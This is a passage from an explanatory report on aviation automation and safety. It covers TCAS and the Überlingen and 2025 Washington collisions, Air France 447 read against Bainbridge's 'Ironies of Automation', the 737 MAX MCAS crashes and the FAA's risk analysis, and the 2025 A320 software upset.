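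TCAS also can't help against an aircraft whose transponder isn't working. In September 2006, a Gol Boeing 737 and a business jet collided over the Amazon while the jet's transponder was not transmitting. Neither crew got an advisory, and all 154 people on the Gol aircraft died. TCAS failed to prevent that collision, but its role in a 2002 collision is harder to classify.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations during equipment maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the planes collided, he told the Tu-154's crew to descend.

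Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending, as the controller had ordered. The controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, told them again to descend. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. But without TCAS, if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. In that sense TCAS induced the collision, because the Boeing left its altitude only in response to a TCAS instruction. The cause was the combination of two sources of instructions, either of which would have worked alone. German investigators found that the rules for resolving conflicts between them were incomplete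 and partly contradictory.

The FAA notes that pilots manoeuvred opposite to the displayed advisory at Überlingen and in an earlier near collision over Japan in 2001. After Überlingen, ICAO made it explicit that a resolution advisory takes priority over air traffic control, and crews now follow the advisory. Under FAA guidance summarised by the NTSB (2026), pilots should respond immediately and manoeuvre as indicated, even if this contradicts air traffic control.

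The software also needed to change. Version 7.0 could reverse its instructions when both aircraft had TCAS, but the reversal logic was weak in a vertical chase, where two aircraft climb or descend together. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a correction was proposed in 2004, after European monitoring found weaknesses when one aircraft did not follow its advisory. The laboratory and an FAA technical centre then evaluated the revised logic. The standard for version 7.1 came out in June 2008, six years after the collision.

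That version also replaced the confusing instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". Crews who heard the old phrase were supposed to climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite and brought the aircraft closer together. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an aviation-safety reference page, reports that European monitoring found many such cases. Europe made the new version mandatory, but the regional jet in the 2025 Washington collision still had version 7.0.

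### The collision near Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport at night collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The NTSB found that the jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" with no indication of where to look. The crew was busy lining up with the runway and had been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

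No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS suppresses these advisories below 900 feet above the ground when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wagner (2026) describes these limits as a tradeoff to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set the limits, aircraft waiting to take off could trigger resolution advisories for crews coming in to land. Later transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of that problem, but nobody adjusted the limits.

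MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment for the NTSB, assuming the pilots obeyed every resolution advisory after a five-second delay. The reductions below are in the risk of a near mid-air collision.

| Change to the equipment | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|
| Existing TCAS, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa, its successor for airliners, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
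| ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, with the jet's limits unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa with today's limits would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but it still would not have issued an instruction to climb or descend. The simulations cover only one encounter, so they don't show how many unnecessary advisories lower limits would cause at other airports. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study the change before requiring it.

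The NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but was ineffective. It listed the limits of the alerting equipment as a contributing factor but attributed the accident mainly to other problems. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and had failed to act on data and recommendations about the danger. A helicopter near the riverbank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, and the helicopter was flying above its permitted height. The tower's controllers were overloaded and issued no safety alert to either crew.

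Near Washington, TCAS left the crew in about as much danger as they would have faced without it, rather than sending anyone into danger as it did at Überlingen. The risk ratio for this encounter was therefore close to 1, however low the average may be. Crews also cannot see this difference from the average. Only one of the five PSA pilots whom investigators asked knew the height below which resolution advisories stop.

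### Ignored warnings, nuisance alerts and satellite interference

Every warning system trades missed dangers against false alarms, and false alarms lead to missed dangers when crews learn to discount warnings. Resolution advisories often sound in routine situations, for example when one aircraft climbs quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another and is about to stop there. They also sound when pilots are keeping apart by sight, because the logic does not allow for the smaller distances this permits. Before version 7.0, some initial advisories required crews to reverse their vertical direction, and the FAA found that pilots did not follow most of these. The designers changed the logic so that crews would be instructed to level off first.

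Routine alerts can also conceal a real hazard. Ground receivers picked up about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of Reagan National between April 2023 and March 2025, according to the NTSB. An FAA and industry safety programme had access to the data before the collision but did not actively monitor them. Better logic can reduce both kinds of error at once. In general FAA studies, ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 percent and reduced alerts by 65 percent.

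Interference with satellite signals has become a new source of false TAWS alarms. Jamming drowns out the signal and spoofing replaces it with a false one, so the aircraft's equipment miscalculates its position or height. TAWS may then compare the flight path with the wrong terrain and issue a pull-up warning at cruising height, or fail to warn the crew about a real mountain nearby. In reports to IATA, jamming was 67 percent more common in 2025 than in 2023, and spoofing was 193 percent more common. IATA's figures don't show how often interference caused false terrain warnings, and better reporting may account for part of the rise.

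A crew that has had several false warnings over a conflict zone may hesitate at a genuine one, as the Superjet's captain did for a different reason. Crews can switch off the look-ahead function and keep the radio-altimeter warnings, but they then have only the protection available in the 1970s. Interference also affects many aircraft in the same area, so their warnings can fail at the same time.

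TCAS avoids this problem because it measures distance by exchanging signals directly with the other aircraft. Some improvements proposed after the Washington collision, including ACAS X and the cockpit traffic displays the NTSB wants, would give up part of that independence because they use positions that aircraft broadcast from satellite navigation. Such a display would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did. ACAS X also interrogates transponders, which should limit the harm from a false position, but a display that relied on broadcasts alone would not have this check.

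### Why severity did not rise

Terrain warnings and TCAS have made controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) and mid-air collisions much rarer, though they haven't eliminated either. The evidence for TCAS comes mostly from simulation, because airliner collisions were always too few to give a precise rate. Since both types of accident are far deadlier than most, making them rarer should have lowered the average severity of the accidents that remain, which is the opposite of the pattern in Wiener's law. In IATA's 2025 data, the two types made up 6 percent of accidents but 28 percent of deaths on board.

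The systems did introduce a new type of failure. Überlingen was as deadly as any other mid-air collision, but by the FAA's figures TCAS prevents more than ten near collisions for each one it induces. Severe accidents of this type therefore became less common per flight, and the record contains no evidence that the induced ones are worse than those the systems prevented.

The narrowness of the task is probably the most important reason. TCAS detects one hazard and chooses from a short list of vertical instructions, so engineers could simulate millions of encounters and look for the ones it made worse. Few automated systems have a task small enough for that. Independence matters too, because a warning system with its own sensors can still work after the crew or the controller has made a mistake. At Überlingen, TCAS and the controller gave instructions independently, but nobody had settled which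 one the pilots should follow.

The advisory design only partly explains these systems' safety record. A pilot can reject a false terrain warning, and a needless climb usually does little harm. By contrast, the automatic propeller device on the Nord 262 acted on a false signal before the crew could stop it. But the freedom to reject warnings also let the Superjet's captain dismiss a correct one. Since Überlingen, the rules for TCAS have removed most of that freedom, because a pilot who stops to judge an instruction may undo the coordination with the other aircraft.

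## Air France 447 and the problem of taking control back from automation

Unlike terrain warnings and TCAS, which leave the flying to the crew, an autopilot flies the plane itself. It switches off when it meets a condition it can't handle, often without advance notice. The pilots must then take over a task they rarely practise, when something has already gone wrong. Better automation could therefore make takeovers rarer but each one more dangerous.

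### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this happens. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that designers who see human operators as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support. In practice, operators have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

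Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become inexperienced again. A takeover also requires more skill than usual, because the process is probably already going wrong.

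The operator must also understand what is happening. People struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use, and they need time to work out the current state of a process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act with much less understanding of the situation.

Watching the automation is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective visual watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

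Her remedies depended on how quickly a failure develops. If a plant can be shut down cheaply, it should shut down automatically, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. For slower failures, operators could keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift, or by practising in a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems may therefore need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

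Bainbridge gave no accident rates, and her argument can be right even if accidents become rarer. It concerns only the last term here:

accidents per flight = emergencies left to the crew per flight × chance that the crew fails to handle one

If automation cuts the number of emergencies left to the crew by 99 percent, and lack of practice triples the crew's chance of failing to handle each one, accidents caused by those failures still fall by 97 percent.

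### The last four minutes of Air France 447

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Search teams took almost two years to recover the Airbus A330's flight recorders from the floor of the Atlantic. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

An aircraft stalls, or loses lift, when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The fly-by-wire A330 has flight-envelope protection that normally prevents a stall even if a pilot holds the control stick all the way back. The protection relies on airspeed, which the aircraft measures with three forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes. The computers use the middle of the three speeds and reject one that differs too much from the others. If the two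 remaining speeds also disagree, or if the speed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the computers switch to alternate law, a set of control rules that has no stall protection and leaves the crew with only a stall warning.

Shortly after two in the morning, at 35,000 feet in cloud, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The captain had left for a rest eight minutes earlier. The less experienced of the two copilots was flying from the right-hand seat.

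| Time after autopilot disconnection | What the automation did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 seconds | The autopilot and then the automatic throttle disconnected. Stall protection ended. | The copilot in the right seat took control, moved the stick sharply left and right, and pulled the nose up. |
| 5 to 15 seconds | The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. No message identified the airspeed fault. | Both copilots noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither called for the procedure. |
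| 15 to 45 seconds | Steering cues came and went on the displays, at times calling for a climb. | The other copilot asked for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but the aircraft kept climbing. |
| 46 seconds | The continuous stall warning began. The tail trim started moving toward nose-up. | The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling up. |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was deep in the stall. | The captain returned, and the copilots told him they had lost control. |
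| After about 2 minutes 10 seconds | The warning came back when the nose went down. | The pilot flying lowered the nose but later pulled it up again. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. |

The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and reached about 38,000 feet, losing speed as it climbed. It then fell at more than 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still above the horizon. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and found that if the pilot flying had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but its pitch and altitude would have changed very little.

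The original fault was also brief. Each airspeed display was wrong for about a minute at most, and all three agreed again soon after the continuous stall warning began. Later in the fall, the stall itself made the speed readings fail again.

### How the automation and the crew each contributed

The crew had to take over from the automation without being told why. The flight-control computers had detected the sudden drop in measured speeds, but the cockpit displays listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have made the crew think flying too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, while the pilots were already trying to make sense of several messages.

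The flight director may have made things worse. It calculates how to follow a chosen path and displays steering cues as crossbars. The crossbars disappeared when the airspeed readings differed. When two of the readings matched, the crossbars came back in a mode that called for a climb. BEA thought the pilot flying might have followed them because he took their return as a sign that they were reliable.

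The stall warning had a more serious flaw. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switched the warning off to prevent false alarms. On Air France 447, the warning therefore stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped. This probably didn't decide the outcome, since BEA considered it doubtless already too late to recover by then. But the flaw made the captain's task much harder, because he came back just as the warning stopped.

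The crew contributed most to the accident by pitching the nose up, in the first seconds and again after the continuous stall warning began. That warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. BEA attributed the initial overreaction to surprise, turbulence and unfamiliar controls, but couldn't establish why the copilot who was flying kept pulling back on the stick. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, or believed, as many pilots did, that an A330 could not stall. The other copilot was trying to diagnose the fault and call the captain back, and couldn't easily see what his colleague was doing with the stick.

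Some of this fits Bainbridge's argument well. The pilot's early inputs kept the aircraft rolling from side to side, much like her description of an inexperienced operator. But neither copilot had ever trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so the accident isn't good evidence that automation had eroded those skills.

The accident also had causes outside the cockpit. Airbus and Air France knew that ice could block the probes, and Air France had begun fitting a replacement model two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had decided not to make the change mandatory. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities relied on the unreliable-airspeed procedure to keep such failures manageable. They didn't notice that crews weren't using it, because earlier flights with blocked probes had ended safely.

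### The crews who kept control

BEA examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and every aircraft stayed within its safe flight envelope. Apart from five deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. These flights are the best evidence that Air France 447 was not the normal result of handing control back to a crew.

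The 13 flights also show how weak the backup was. Four crews did not recognize that their airspeed readings were unreliable, and BEA found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure for it. The stall warning activated on nine of the flights. When BEA compared statements from crews in similar events, it found that many had considered the warning inconsistent with their situation. They kept control mainly by holding a steady attitude or descending. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more generally that procedures, training and automation depend on people's ability to vary what they do, although safety specialists often treat that variability as a defect.

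The 13 successes in 13 flights can't be treated as a recovery rate, because BEA chose flights with enough data to study and left out several others. Even if the 13 had been a random sample, the true chance of losing control could have been as high as about 21 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

One of the flights outside the sample came closer to disaster. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, then pushed down hard when the stall warning sounded. For about four minutes the forces on the aircraft ranged from nearly twice normal gravity to slightly below zero, but its altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The Air France 447 pilots made a similar startled overreaction, but they did not respond to the stall warning by lowering the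 nose.

Blocked probes had also led to a fatal stall long before fly-by-wire airliners existed. In December 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 in New York State left the probe heaters off. Ice made the airspeed appear to rise during the climb, so the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. All three people on board died. Airbus's automation later added new ways to misread such a failure.

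### Mode confusion and Asiana 214

On Air France 447, the automation stopped working. A crew can also lose control while the automation is working normally, if they misunderstand which mode it is in and therefore what it will do next. This is called mode confusion.

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, because the target altitude was set above the aircraft. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a hold mode, where it no longer controlled speed, but the pilot believed it would still keep the aircraft from getting too slow. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crew tried to climb away, and the tail struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.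 US investigators mainly blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but they also cited the complexity of the automatic throttle and autopilot and the way Boeing's documentation described them.

Mode confusion was already a familiar problem. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by a joint FAA and industry working group, found that mode errors had persisted since a 1996 FAA study. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too heavily on automation and hesitated to intervene, and it recommended more training in manual flying. But it noted that pilots often deal with malfunctions and other risks before they become accidents. Those successes rarely appear in accident records, so looking only at failed takeovers makes failure seem more common than it is.

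### Which flying skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The researchers compared three set-ups: full automation, hand-flying with the flight director and automatic throttle on, and hand-flying without the flight director. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. While descending toward the airport, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed targets with full automation, 11 with the flight director and automatic throttle, and 7 without the flight director. Differences this small could be due to chance. Pilots did worse when they had to abandon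 a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the hand-flying set-ups and 2 of 32 in the other.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental side of flying. None of them practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer. When asked to do so, all but one could tune a beacon, but they missed 5 of 32 altitude targets, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. The researchers also disabled the warnings and introduced three instrument failures, including a blockage that made every airspeed reading wrong. Recognising failures was one of the tasks where the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems than in basic handling.

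Attention may be part of the explanation. When asked, pilots said they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time under full automation and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more with the automation on tended to do worse on the mental tasks. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe found a similar split between manual and mental skills. After four months without flying, pilots kept most of their ability to handle the controls but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the aircraft's position.

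These results support Bainbridge's argument about understanding more strongly than her argument about manual control. They don't measure how much skill pilots lost because of automation, since the 2014 study had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group who had always flown without automation. Its 16 pilots were also volunteers.

Regulators have since required or encouraged more practice. A US rule issued in November 2013 required airline pilots to train in simulators to recover from full stalls, with a deadline of March 2019. FAA guidance from 2022 advises airlines to train pilots in manual flying and give them opportunities to do it in service. But simulators can't fully reproduce a real takeover. The BEA pointed out that trainees usually know roughly which failure is coming, so they don't experience the surprise that overwhelmed the crew of Air France 447.

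### Whether these crashes outnumber the ones automation prevented

Crashes that follow a failed takeover can be as deadly as any in aviation. In December 2014, the crew of an AirAsia A320 also lost their autopilot and stall protection, after cutting power to flight computers while trying to clear a fault. They stalled the aircraft, and all 162 people on board died. But the 727 that crashed in 1974 had no such protection, and its stall also killed everyone on board. A stall that continues to the ground kills nearly everyone, whatever the level of automation. Other automation-related crashes are far less deadly: 99 percent of those on board survived Asiana 214, a mode-confusion crash. These cases are too few to compare average severity, but they give no reason to think that automation makes a loss of control worse once it has begun.

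Frequency is harder to compare directly, because standard accident categories such as loss of control in flight (LOC-I) and controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) describe what happened to the aircraft, not whether its automation confused the crew. However, the total rate of fatal accidents sets an upper limit on the rate caused by such confusion. In Airbus's figures, fly-by-wire aircraft had 0.04 fatal accidents of all kinds per million flights, while generation 2 jets had 0.34 from LOC-I alone. Even if confusion about automation had caused every fatal accident in fly-by-wire aircraft, those accidents would still be about eight times rarer than fatal LOC-I accidents in generation 2 jets. Adding Air India 171 and the two 737 MAX crashes would not close that gap.

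Severe accidents became rarer per flight, although automation doesn't account for the whole difference, and more hand-flying practice might have made the newer aircraft safer still. Bainbridge's argument is a good explanation of why some of the remaining accidents happen and why pilots need to practise for emergencies that most of them will never face.

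## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and defects shared by a whole fleet

The crew of Air France 447 lost control after their automation switched off. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation stayed on and pushed the nose down, and the crews couldn't stop it in time. Every MAX flew with the same software, so any of them could have crashed the same way. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one defect makes many units fail in the same way because they share a design.

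### How MCAS worked

The MAX entered service in May 2017 as the fourth generation of the 737. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit higher and farther forward. When the nose is very high, the engine housings add lift, which makes it easier for a pilot to pull the nose even higher. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in that situation (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). Boeing also wanted 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and it left MCAS out of their manuals.

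MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally control pitch with the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser, but tilting the whole stabiliser has a stronger effect. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little under ten seconds. An early design allowed only 0.6 degrees and also required a high g-force reading, a condition Boeing dropped when it extended MCAS to lower speeds. Two full activations that nobody countered could take the stabiliser close to its limit, where pulling back on the control column might no longer raise the nose.

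The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight, so one false reading was enough to activate it. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and it could repeat this for as long as the false reading lasted. To stop it permanently, pilots had to flip two cutoff switches, which also disabled the electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

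Boeing accepted the single sensor because it assumed a crew would recognise and counter the fault within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

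### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali fitted a Lion Air MAX with a replacement left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated repeatedly on that evening's flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit, the crew used the cutoff switches, and they landed safely. But their written report left out the switches and the continuous stall warning. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, found that mechanics made no effective repair after the crew's incomplete report.

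The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air 610:

1. The captain's stall warning began as the aircraft left the ground, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.
2. The crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down. When they extended the flaps again it stopped, but they did not know why.
3. They retracted the flaps a second time. Over about six minutes, the captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times.
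4. He handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel each activation. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The MAX was supposed to alert crews when its two sensors disagreed. Boeing had mistakenly made that alert work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Information about MCAS and the cutoff switches had been available to its pilots for four months.

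1. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, and the captain's stall warning began.
2. After the crew retracted the flaps and the autopilot disconnected, MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed partway back, and five seconds later MCAS activated again.
3. The crew flipped the cutoff switches, as the instructions said. But the engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn.
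4. They apparently switched the electric trim back on and made two brief nose-up inputs. MCAS activated once more, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board.

Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure on an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird strike more likely. Either way, the sensors on the two aircraft failed for unrelated reasons, but both aircraft had the same software, which turned any such failure into a dive.

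Both crews made mistakes, including failing to reduce thrust in time. On the flight before Lion Air 610, another crew had kept control of the same aircraft with the same fault. But the pilots in both crashes were already flying by hand, so these were not failed takeovers of the kind Bainbridge described, in which a machine hands back a task it can no longer do. The pilots had to work out that a system was undoing their inputs while also dealing with several false warnings.

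### The accident rate before the grounding

Industry officials using unofficial data estimated that the MAX had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights before it was grounded in March 2019, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. Two crashes at that rate would mean about a million flights, but nobody has published an official count.

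A rough check suggests that this figure is too high. Airlines had about 390 MAXs at the grounding, some 660 days after the first passenger flight. If deliveries had been even, the fleet would have averaged about 195 aircraft over that period. Aviation Safety Network records 443 flights for the Lion Air aircraft in its 11 weeks of service, or about 5.75 a day. If every MAX had flown that often, the fleet would have made about 740,000 flights. The true total is probably lower, because deliveries sped up toward the end and Lion Air's routes were short.

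Two events also leave a wide margin for chance. The table gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate, assuming that crashes occur independently:

| Assumed flights | Fatal crashes per million flights | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.0 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 740,000 | 2.7 | 0.33 to 9.8 |
| 500,000 | 4.0 | 0.48 to 14.4 |

The previous generation, the 737-600 to -900, has a lifetime rate of 0.07 to 0.08 fatal total losses per million flights. The MAX's rate was at least 25 times as high on the central estimates, and about three times as high even at the bottom of the lowest interval. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more fatal losses in a million flights would have been about 0.3 percent.

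That figure slightly overstates the case, because people calculated it only after the MAX had crashed twice, and some new model will eventually have a bad start by luck. But luck can't explain why both crashes began with a false sensor reading and involved the same software.

A defect like this can account for a large share of the deaths in a very safe industry. The two crashes were among 31 fatal accidents in Boeing's figures for 2016–2025, but they caused 346 of the 1,115 deaths on board, or 31 percent. They were no deadlier than other crashes in which an airliner dives into the ground. But MCAS induced the risk and, unlike TCAS, which also induces some collisions, provided almost no benefit to offset it. MCAS was there for extreme nose-high flight, which airline crews hardly ever encounter.

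### Why the FAA let the MAX keep flying

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to use the cutoff switches to recover from the fault. The order did not name MCAS. In an analysis dated 3 December, the agency applied its standard method for assessing risk in airliners and concluded that if Boeing did not change the system, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. FlightGlobal reported this finding when the House committee released the document a year later.

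The analysis assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, in service for 30 to 45 years. Its prediction works out at one crash every two or three years, the rate given in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. If each aircraft flew four times a day, a fleet of that size would have about one fatal loss every two years at the previous 737's rate, so this defect would have nearly doubled the number of fatal losses.

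The FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its order and react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The agency argued that the fleet could keep flying because crews now had instructions and Boeing was preparing a permanent fix, so the planes would be exposed to the risk for only a short time. In Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the FAA says it used the analysis to validate the order to pilots. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the agency had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety.

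An interim measure can be reasonable, and regulators often allow aircraft with known defects to fly until a scheduled repair. The FAA's larger error was in its estimate of the crash risk. The fleet of early 2019 was about a twelfth the size of the one the FAA assumed, so by its own numbers the next crash should have been 25 to 37 years away. It came after 132 days, and by the same numbers the chance of a crash that soon was little more than 1 percent. The only crew known to have faced the fault after the order used the cutoff switches but still crashed.

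The FAA's 1 percent estimate of the failure rate among crews was poor even in December 2018, but one event can't show that the true rate was 50 or 90 percent. Of the two crews known to have had the fault by then, one had crashed and the other had help from a third pilot. The estimate depended on pilots performing well in the kind of confusion that had just killed 189 people, although the FAA could argue that the two crews had no instructions. A National Academies panel later made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the panel.

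After the second crash, most other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March. It could not fly passengers in the United States again until November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree and only once for each false reading. Boeing also limited MCAS so that pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column.

### The JetBlue upset and the A320 software action

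On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but the jolt left 18 passengers and four flight attendants with minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

JetBlue's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, traced the movement to one of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which convert commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components. According to *Single Event Upset*, by the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, Airbus ruled out everything except a high-energy particle that had struck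 the electronics and changed a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. STCE notes that no solar particle storm was under way on the day of the upset, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system a more plausible cause. Aircraft electronics have always had to cope with both, but the software had changed. The European regulator, EASA, attributes the vulnerability to an update called L104. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) lists L104 as part of its "Safety Beyond Standard" programme, so the weakness came with an intended safety improvement.

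About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, more than half the global A320 fleet, according to Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). EASA ordered airlines to remove L104 before each aircraft's next passenger flight. For most aircraft, this meant reloading the previous software version, which took about two hours. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour, costing $255, for each of about 550 American aircraft. Some older computers needed new hardware. Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix by 1 December, three days after the alert.

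Investigators have not yet confirmed the cause. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's investigation remained open in late August, according to its record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's files.

### Why one defect killed 346 people and the other killed nobody

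| | 737 MAX | A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft affected | About 390 | About 6,000 |
| First accident or injury | 189 killed | 22 minor injuries |
| Time until the fleet was grounded or fixed | 135 days | 29 days to the order, 3 more for nearly all repairs |
| Harm in the meantime | 157 killed | None reported |
| Remedy | New software and training, after 20 months on the ground | Mostly a return to the previous software |

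The A320's redundancy limited the harm from a single fault. In critical aircraft systems, several computers usually make the same calculation, and the system discards any result that differs from the rest. A particle strike normally affects only one computer, and only briefly. Daniels (2026) suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that L104 added a function that the other computers did not check, but calls this a guess. Even so, the aircraft recovered within seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* says the drop probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other. MCAS had no such backup, and its false input persisted, so it kept repeating the same dangerous action.

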